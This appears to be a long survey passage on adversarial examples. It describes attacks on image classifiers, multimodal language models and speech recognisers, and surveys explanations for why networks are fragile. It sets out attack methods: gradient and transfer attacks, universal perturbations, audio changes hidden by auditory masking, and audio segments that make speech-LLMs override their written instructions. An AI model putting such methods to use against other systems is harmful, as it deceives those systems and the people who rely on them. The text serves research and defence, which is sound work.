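Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from papers that proposed defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported for all but one network, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13. Four networks ended below 0.3%, including one with a reported robust accuracy of 64%. Published robustness figures from before such standard tests are therefore suspect.

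Networks with no defence do even worse. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard classifier of small colour photographs has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255.

### One change for nearly all images

So far each image has needed its own search. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change v that alters the label of most images when added to them. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v doesn't alter an image's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the allowed size. It passes over the set repeatedly until v alters the label of enough images.

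*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) describes single patterns that change a network's labels for most images they are added to. Each pattern was computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, altered no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels, and was tested on 50,000 other images. Across six networks, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of unseen images. These rates include images whose labels were already wrong. People can often just make out a change of 10 levels, about 4% of the brightness range, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

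The classifier put most of the altered images into a few dominant classes, which nobody had chosen in advance. A linear classifier would behave similarly, because adding a fixed v to any image adds a fixed amount to each class's score and so favours the same few classes. The linear account explains this pattern, which would be very odd if every image had its own unrelated weak spots.

### Changes that carry over to other networks

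The gradient attacks above need the network's parameters. An attacker who doesn't have them can compute the change on another network, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the intended one, the victim. Researchers call this transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues observed from the start that changes computed to fool one network can also fool another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The smallest changes that fooled the first network misled the second on only 5.9% of test digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they made the changes about half as large again, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the new size still caused under 3% errors. The two networks had no training images in common, so memorised peculiarities of the data cannot explain why the same changes fooled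 both.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so share its weaknesses. They tested this by giving a linear classifier images altered to fool a deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They also tested a network that is far from linear because its neurons respond only near particular points. When it and the deep network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Random guessing among nine wrong digits would give about 11%, so even this network often made the same mistakes as the deep one.

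Universal changes also transfer between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks and found that a change computed for one altered 39% to 74% of the labels another assigned.

A stronger attack on the surrogate can transfer worse to other classifiers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step images fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, but they fooled VGG-16, a classifier of a similar type, only 36.5% of the time. The one-step images fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time. Presumably the extra steps fit the change to details that only ResNet-50 has. The ten-step images fooled a vision transformer, a newer and quite different design, just 7.5% of the time. Methods designed for transfer do far better, and one fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time and the transformer 46.3% of the time. All these rates are for changes of up to 16/255, twice the common limit, so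 they are weak evidence about changes that nobody could see.

### Current vision models

Many current systems are multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model takes these as input along with the text. CLIP, a widely used encoder, learned from pairs of images and captions instead of fixed class labels, which might have made it less fragile.

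Models that combine vision and language are still vulnerable to small changes in an image. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that uses CLIP, with full access to its parameters. They scored its captions by how closely they matched captions written by people. LLaVA scored 121.3 on unaltered photographs. Changing each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range cut the score to 12.9, and a stronger attack at 8/255 cut it to 1.6. Its average accuracy on questions about images fell from 54.6% to 14.0% and then to zero. Attacks designed to produce a particular false caption succeeded nearly every time. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also found that LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder fails almost completely at 8/255.

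The choice of encoder makes a large difference. When Malik and colleagues replaced CLIP with an encoder pretrained on altered images, the caption score was 122.7 on unaltered photographs and 109.7 at 4/255, though the strongest attack still halved the score. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images built on different encoders. Attacks on detectors that used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, still succeeded up to 62% of the time, but attacks on detectors that used CLIP or a third encoder succeeded more often. The paper attributes the difference to DINOv2's training, which favours the structure of objects over texture.

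Companies do not publish the parameters of the leading commercial models, so attackers have to rely on transfer or repeated queries. In 2023, one set of transferred images fooled Bard 22% of the time, Bing's chatbot 26%, GPT-4V 45% and ERNIE 86%, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Its images made the models respond as if they were seeing a different scene, chosen beforehand, in 77.1% of cases on average. Two earlier methods reached 36.2% and 44.0%, and the best earlier one about 65%. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably protect them and sometimes made the effect stronger. The 2023 and 2026 rates come from different tests, so we can't tell from them whether models have become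 easier or harder to fool, but the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

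## Why do speech recognisers transcribe words that nobody said?

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a speech recogniser writes out a sequence of letters or words, so an attacker who wants a particular false sentence has to get every part of it right. Researchers have managed this since 2018, with changes to the sound that listeners barely notice. Even without an attack, some recognisers produce sentences that nobody said, especially from recordings with long pauses or background noise.

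### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, that trace the sound wave. DeepSpeech, an open recogniser that researchers have often attacked, splits the list into 50 frames per second and computes how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then assigns each frame a probability for every letter, a space, and a special blank symbol.

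Two rules turn a string of frame symbols into text: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "hh-e-ll-lo" becomes "hello". Any string that reduces to a phrase in this way is an alignment of that phrase. The word "cat" has seven alignments in four frames and about 23 million in one second of audio. The probability of a phrase p, given a recording x, is the sum over all its alignments π:

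Pr(p | x) = Σ_π y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_N(π_N),

where yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of the symbol πᵢ at frame i. Training minimises −log Pr(p | x) for the correct transcript. This is the connectionist temporal classification loss, or CTC loss, and a standard algorithm computes it without listing the alignments.

### A sentence of the attacker's choice

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes errors of any kind. A targeted attack has to produce a particular sentence. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech with full access to its parameters and counted a success only if the transcript matched the target phrase t exactly. As with images, they followed gradients to a small change δ, but their loss covered all the alignments of t:

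minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ.

Here c sets the balance between the two terms, and dB(x) is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest sample in x. The constraint limits how loud the change can be relative to the recording. Each time the search found a change that worked, Carlini and Wagner lowered τ and continued searching until they found no further solution.

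Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and tried to alter each one so that a speech recogniser would transcribe it as each of ten wrong phrases. Every attempt succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 dB, meaning the loudest sample of the change was about 3% as large as the loudest sample of the recording. They compare this to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. Finding one such change took about an hour on a single graphics card.

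Each extra character in the target transcript added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence took −20 dB, but changes below −45 dB were enough to make it transcribe speech as silence. This partly explains why long recordings were easier to attack, since the attacker can have unneeded sounds transcribed as silence.

A single gradient step could cause errors but could not make the recogniser output a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first, then levelled off well short of the target. The linear explanation, which works fairly well for images, therefore works poorly for targeted attacks on this recogniser. Carlini and Wagner think this is because the frequency analysis and the many recurrent steps make the output far from linear in the sound.

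The attack also failed when Carlini and Wagner played the altered sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone. Even random noise too weak to change an ordinary transcript removed the planted phrases. The researchers could make a phrase survive such noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion, or survive MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more, but they left loudspeaker playback as an open problem.

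### Hiding the change from the ear

The change can be audible even when its size is limited. People notice a faint hiss in a quiet passage but miss a much stronger sound next to a loud one at a similar frequency. MP3 encoders use this effect, called auditory masking, to discard sounds that nobody would hear. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used it to hide attacks on an older kind of recogniser that is only partly neural.

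Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used auditory masking to attack Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. For each short stretch of a recording, they computed the masking level at each frequency, below which a listener would not hear an added sound. They first found a small change, within a size limit, that made Lingvo output the target sentence. Then they replaced the size limit with a penalty for any part of the change above the masking level.

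All 1,000 attacks made Lingvo transcribe the target sentence exactly, although it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. Listeners reported background noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. They reported it in 66% of the recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's method. When listeners heard an original and its altered version side by side, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the changes were not perfectly hidden.

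Qin and colleagues also optimised the change over many simulated rooms, each with its own echoes. About 63% of these attacks worked in simulated rooms that were not used in the optimisation. Adding the masking penalty cut this to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of those recordings. These tests did not use a real loudspeaker. *Imperio* (2019) succeeded through the air in several rooms, even when only reflected sound reached the microphone, but the recogniser it attacked was partly neural.

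### Whisper and audio language models

OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Its encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers. Its decoder then writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, basing each token on both the sound and the text so far.

Researchers usually score recognisers by word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), the largest Whisper model had an error rate of 1.6% on clear read speech. The rate rose to 32.6% with white noise as strong as the speech, and to 34.1% under an untargeted attack that changed the audio by a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy. Whisper's large training set made it much more resistant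 to random noise than a comparison model, but hardly more resistant to untargeted attacks.

Targeted attacks were harder. Olivier and Raj tried to make nine versions of Whisper transcribe 17 recordings of other sentences as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They gave extra weight to the first token, which was the hardest to change, and succeeded on 9 to 17 recordings, depending on the version.

Ordinary recognisers are still vulnerable in 2026. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing attacks on a small Whisper model. The attacks raised its error rate from 4.75% on unaltered speech to between 39.5% and 99.5%. The most damaging one makes Whisper end its transcript almost at once. Training on attacked recordings cut the error rate under that attack to about 6%. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, cut it to 7.5%. Shen (2025) had suggested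 such filters as a defence in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*.

Liao and colleagues then got around these defences by altering a compact description of the speech and synthesising new audio from it, instead of adding noise to the recording. The error rate stayed between 57% and 79% under every defence they tried, so robustness to one kind of small change is evidently a poor guide to robustness to another.

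An attacker can target live speech without knowing what the speaker will say next. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the next words and generated three seconds of interference in about 0.6 seconds. The error rate of wav2vec 2.0, another widely used recogniser, rose from 2% to 35.6%. The interference had 1% of the energy of the speech, a much looser limit than in the Whisper experiments.

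Language models that take audio as input have the same weakness. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes single audio segments that silence such a model, or make it do a different task from the one in its written instructions, with success rates above 95%. In *SoundBreak* (2026), changing only the sound cut a video question-answering model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

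### Do attacks carry over between recognisers?

Changes computed to fool one image classifier often fool others. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, noted that most attempts to transfer gradient attacks between recognisers had failed. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They found that no targeted attack transferred between DeepSpeech models, whichever part of the system they altered. So they built a toy recogniser for nine spoken digits, trained five copies with identical settings, and changed one feature at a time.

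| Version of the toy recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording, not one per frame | 99% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| Learned layers in place of the fixed frequency analysis | 60% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

The last result is close to what simple probability predicts. If each word transfers with probability 0.42, independently of the others, all four transfer with probability 0.42⁴, or about 3%. For a 15-word sentence, the chance would be about two in a million. Transfer was nearly perfect when the recogniser gave a single label, so sound itself is not the obstacle.

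Targeted transfer can work between recognisers that first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, although Abdullah and colleagues had concluded that real recognisers would probably stay resistant to it. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, computed targeted changes on two such models and tried them on 12 others. Six, pretrained on similar data, got between 50% and 81% of the target words right. Two with different pretraining data got about 20%, and four without this kind of pretraining got under 8%. These figures give credit for partly correct sentences, so they can't be compared directly with the rates in the table. A separate experiment varied only the amount of pretraining and confirmed that it matters. The changes probably transfer because pretrained models come to rely on similar features of speech.

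Untargeted attacks transfer more easily, because any wrong words count as success. Even the four models that resisted the target sentences had error rates of 63% to 91% on the altered recordings. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where a company trains a public recogniser further on its own data and keeps the result private. Changes to recordings computed on the public version raised the private versions' average error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% across three languages and four models. A defence designed for this case lowered it to 27.8%.

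Attacks transfer less well between recognisers of different designs. Liao and colleagues found that most existing attacks computed on Whisper had little effect on recognisers trained with the CTC loss, although their own attack raised the error rates of two such recognisers to about 40%. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), three earlier methods each worked on only some of four commercial recognisers, while a new method worked on all four. So it is still hard to make an unrelated recogniser write a chosen sentence, but it is no longer hard to ruin the transcript of a closely related one.

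### Invented sentences without an attacker

In 2023 Whisper transcribed an unaltered recording about rescuing a cat from a tree and added that others "sat next to her and fondled her". *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports this and many similar hallucinations in transcripts of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

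They split the interviews into 13,140 segments, averaging ten seconds, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Hallucinations usually differed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said. Checking these by hand confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any hallucination that was the same in both runs.

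The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful. The harmful ones described violence or sexual acts, invented names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated a broadcaster or website. The word error rate doesn't distinguish such inventions from misheard words, because both count the same. Fortune (2024) also published interviews in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described invented passages.

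Koenecke and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that Whisper's decoder resembles a language model. When the sound carries little information about words, the most likely next token depends mostly on the text so far, so Whisper adds plausible text until an end marker becomes more likely. Each invented word then influences the next. Many invented phrases, such as "Thank you for watching!", resemble the ends of online videos, which suggests that such text was common in the training data.

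The second cause is long pauses. In recordings of people with aphasia, speech was absent or very faint for 41% of the time, and the hallucination rate was 1.7%. In the control group, the figures were 15% and 1.2%. But pauses are only part of the explanation. Segments with hallucinations had only slightly more non-speech on average than those without, at 29% compared with 26%. The number of words spoken was also a clear predictor in a statistical model that included non-speech time.

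By December 2023 Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments, probably because it had been updated. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies did not hallucinate on any of them, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the comparison favours the competitors because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures, and the other systems might have failed on different audio.

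Recordings with no speech give a more direct test, because any words in the transcript are invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) treats such sounds as accidental adversarial examples. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), that study found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of its non-speech recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same model on another test set. The rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds, but both figures are far above the 1.4% for recordings of speech.

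Recognisers from other developers share this problem with OpenAI's Whisper. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other systems, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings. Whisper's errors may also spread to recognisers that developers have trained on its transcripts (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026).

The simplest fix is to delete any phrase in the transcript that appears on a list of common inventions. This catches stock phrases like the video sign-offs, but not a one-off sentence about a stranger's illness. Other fixes change the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) adjusts some of the model's attention heads, the components that select which information to use at each step, and reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on non-speech audio with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues found that the encoder's internal numbers largely distinguish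 sounds that lead to hallucinations from those that don't. Shifting these numbers while the model runs cut the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* trains a model to recognise when the sound is too uncertain to transcribe, and reports a hallucination rate of 4.5% on the noise recordings.

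## Are the inputs that fool a network really like its training data?

Whisper was built to transcribe speech, so the text it invents for recordings without speech is easier to excuse than a wrong label on a clear photograph. Some researchers would excuse errors on adversarial examples for the same reason. They think an altered photograph lies outside the set of natural images, in a region where the network had no training examples and its output is more or less arbitrary. Others have found errors on inputs from the same set as the training data. The two groups disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "in-distribution" in different senses.

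### What "in-distribution" can mean

In the statistical sense, inputs are like the training data if they are drawn from the same random process. Adversarial examples as a group clearly fail this test, since a classifier that is right on 95% of fresh samples would not be wrong on nearly all adversarial examples if they came from that process. But the test is about where a whole collection of images came from, so it applies poorly to a single image, as Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable*.

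For a single image, we can ask whether the process that generated the training data could have produced it. If we shift, stretch, slant and rotate a 28-by-28-pixel picture of the letter A in one font, six numbers describe each change, so the pictures form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions. Researchers call such a surface the data manifold and assume that photographs lie on something similar, though nobody can define it explicitly.

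Finally, people call an altered image in-distribution when it looks like an ordinary one. An image can look ordinary without being on the manifold. For example, changing a few background pixels from black to nearly black takes the letter off the manifold, but the change is too small to notice. A 40-degree rotation is easy to see, even though the letter stays on the manifold. Adversarial examples usually look ordinary because attackers limit the size of the change, so the dispute is about whether they lie on the manifold.

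### Searching on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated pictures of letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly the manifold on which the pictures lie. They attacked classifiers in the usual way and looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. This point was almost always the original picture, so the change made by the attack pointed almost straight out of the manifold.

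This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a random change in 784 dimensions also has over 99% of its length at right angles to a six-dimensional surface. The result shows only that the attack did not favor changes that stay on the surface.

Confining the search to the manifold is more informative. For the letters, Stutz and colleagues searched over the numbers that set each letter's shift and rotation. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, they trained networks to turn ten numbers into an image of a given class, and searched over those ten. They found errors this way too, but with much more difficulty, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of these attacks both fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors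 on the manifold are test errors found by a search. The results for letters are the strongest evidence, because the image-generating networks were imperfect and most of their altered faces were not very realistic.

Kindermans and Staats ran a larger version of this comparison. They generated 60-by-60-pixel images of random curves and trained a network to decide whether each curve crosses itself. A program can compute the correct label for any curve, so they could label as many images as they wanted and recheck the labels after an attack. After training on 66 million images, the network classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Pixel changes with a total length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut this to 12.86%. They also attacked the 1,200 numbers that generate each curve, so the altered images stayed on the manifold. The most damaging of nine attack sizes cut accuracy only to 94.8%.

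Many of the errors on the manifold were also hard cases for people. So with enough data, a network can become quite reliable on the manifold while remaining very easy to fool just off it. Nobody can repeat this test on photographs, but one measurement supports the same conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a class of natural images has about 20 dimensions, although each image consists of 3,072 numbers. They then adjusted random static until an ordinary classifier was 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. The resulting images spread over about 3,060 dimensions. The classifier therefore gives confident answers almost everywhere, although its training data covered only a tiny part of the space.

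### Errors among perfectly ordinary points

Inputs that a network misclassifies can also lie close to typical points and still belong to the data distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with a task whose data distribution is known exactly. The inputs are points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network classifies each point by which sphere it is on.

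"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. Projected gradient descent, started from random points on the inner sphere and moved back onto it after every step, found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Every point on the sphere is equally likely, so these errors are in-distribution in the sense that the process generating the training data could have produced them.

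A simpler network shows how this can happen. With squaring as its activation function, the boundary between its two answers has the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, and well over half of the α's ended up outside this range. It still made no errors on 20 million test points. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the α's, and the values that are too high and too low cancel out. A point that lies mostly along one axis with α above 1 gets the wrong answer, but random sampling practically never produces one.

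Training on the average loss can even create such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started from a version of this network with every α correct and trained it further. The average loss on test data fell while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps their search found errors again.

The sphere experiment refutes the claim that adversarial examples have to lie off the data manifold, but it is weaker evidence about where an image classifier's adversarial examples lie. The inner sphere has 499 dimensions, whereas natural image classes seem to have about 20, and when Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors. Points on a sphere also aren't pictures, so the idea of a change too small for a person to see doesn't apply to them. Finally, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the space that real image classes occupy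 shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, while most theories of this kind assume that each class is spread out widely.

For photographs, the evidence favours the view that the usual attacks move images off the data manifold. But that isn't enough to explain why they fool classifiers, because random noise also moves images off the manifold, and classifiers tolerate a good deal of noise.

### Why random noise rarely finds the errors

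Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image, at distance d. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ, then

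d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 3,072 numbers and the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

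Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. They argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation, since a classifier that sometimes fails in heavy noise should have errors about this close to its test images.

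The same geometry explains why moderate noise finds so little. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the mathematician Desmond Higham, prove in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* that if the noise is k times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, the chance of crossing it is at most

½(1 − 1/k²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of dimensions. For k = 10 and n = 3,072, this is about one in ten million. The reason is the cancellation that makes random changes so weak against a linear classifier.

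They tested this on networks trained to tell pairs of classes apart and on two standard ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they followed the gradient in a straight line until the network's answer changed, then tried 2,000 random changes that were two, five or ten times as long. The table gives the results on test images. Its last three columns cover only the images where the gradient change fooled the network, and show the share for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes also fooled it.

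| Data | Fooled by a chosen change | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The pattern fits the theory, and the effect is strongest for ImageNet, where images have 150,528 numbers. But the theory predicts far fewer errors than the experiment found. At one chance in ten million per try, 2,000 tries should fool the network on about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they fooled it on two in five. The most likely reason is that a single straight line often misses the nearest error. If the nearest error is really a third as far away as the one the attack found, noise ten times as long as the attack is 30 times as long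 as the true distance. The flat-boundary formula then gives an error rate of about 3%, which 2,000 tries would easily detect. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

Sutton and colleagues also show that the effect depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. In a model where the two classes touch, typical points lie so close to the boundary that random noise still causes errors, however high the dimension. With any fixed gap, the chance of such an error falls exponentially as the dimension grows. Separating the classes is desirable in itself, but it also makes the remaining weakness harder to detect with random tests.

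### Training and testing with noise

If heavy noise and chosen changes lead to the same errors, training on noisy images should help against both, and on the curve images it did. When Kindermans and Staats added noise with σ = 0.08 during training, accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They describe this as inflating the manifold until it contains the attacked images. But the noise had a typical length of 4.8, so almost no noisy training image was within 0.15 of its clean original. The network had to extend what it learned from these distant images to the region close to the originals.

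Noise training does less for photographs. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Noise training generally gave moderate protection against attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that noise hardly reduced the share of images open to attack and that large noise lowered accuracy a lot. But their measure counts any successful change up to a length of 5, so a network could become somewhat harder to fool without scoring any better. The 66 million training curves probably explain much of the difference between curves and photographs, since no photograph collection used in these experiments is nearly that large.

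A clean test set can miss the problem completely, as the 20 million correctly classified points on the spheres show. Adding noise to the test images helps only a little. If an engineer tests 2,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1 and sees no errors, the error rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Even if the boundary is flat, the formula then rules out errors only within a distance of about 0.3. The usual attack limit of eight brightness levels per number allows a change of length 1.7. To rule out errors that far away with the same noise, the engineer would have to show that the error rate is below one in 10⁶⁷. Stronger noise would require fewer copies, but ordinary classifiers make too many mistakes on such noisy images.

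Failing a noise test is more informative than passing one. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy on noisy inputs. A quick noise test would have raised doubts about these defences before anyone designed an attack specifically for them.

Ordinary image processing can also expose a weakness that a noise test misses. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier that had been trained with noise. It labelled 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% when it was given copies of such images saved as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had chosen the change to fool the network.

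## Why do accurate classifiers have wrong answers so close by?

Classifiers tolerate much larger random changes than deliberately chosen ones, so there must be particular directions in which a tiny step changes the answer. The linear explanation shows how tiny changes add up along such a direction, but not why trained networks have these directions. Researchers have looked for the cause in the data, the geometry of high-dimensional space, the architecture, gradient descent, the way layers store information, and the shape of the region a network assigns to each class.

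### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the label. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

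A small change to the input can change the answer of even the most accurate classifier. Suppose a classifier uses two independent measurements. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.03 and −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Used alone, the first gives the right answer 84% of the time and the second 99.9%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 300, and an average member of the first class scores 1 + 9 = 10. Lowering the second measurement by 0.034 makes the score negative, which changes the classifier's answer. A classifier that used only the first measurement would withstand a change about thirty times as large, but it would be wrong on 16% of inputs.

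To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier chose that class. They then labeled the altered image with that class. To a person, about nine in ten of these labels look wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The changes must therefore contain information that helps distinguish real classes, such as cats and dogs.

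Some of that information may come from features that people would also recognise if they were stronger. A change towards "cat", for example, could add faint traces of whiskers. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which every image of a class received the label of the next class. In that version, relying on the visible features would lead to wrong answers, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels.

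Fragile features would also explain why a change that fools one network can fool others, since networks trained on the same task would pick up the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

Not every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained from different starting weights. The search succeeded on 98.6% of images, and the changes fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. A new network also learned nothing useful from these changes. In the shifted-label experiment, it got 2.5% of test images right, compared with 23.7% after an ordinary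 attack of the same size. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause, and that their account would lead them to expect such results from changes that don't transfer.

Crawford and colleagues tested how common the two kinds are. They measured how much each successful attack on one network shifted the average output of four separately trained copies, as a fraction of the usual difference between real images of the two classes. With changes of at most 1/255, 64% of the attacks shifted that average by less than a tenth of the usual difference. At 8/255, the usual limit, only 0.2% did, so nearly all successful attacks at that limit exploit something the copies have in common.

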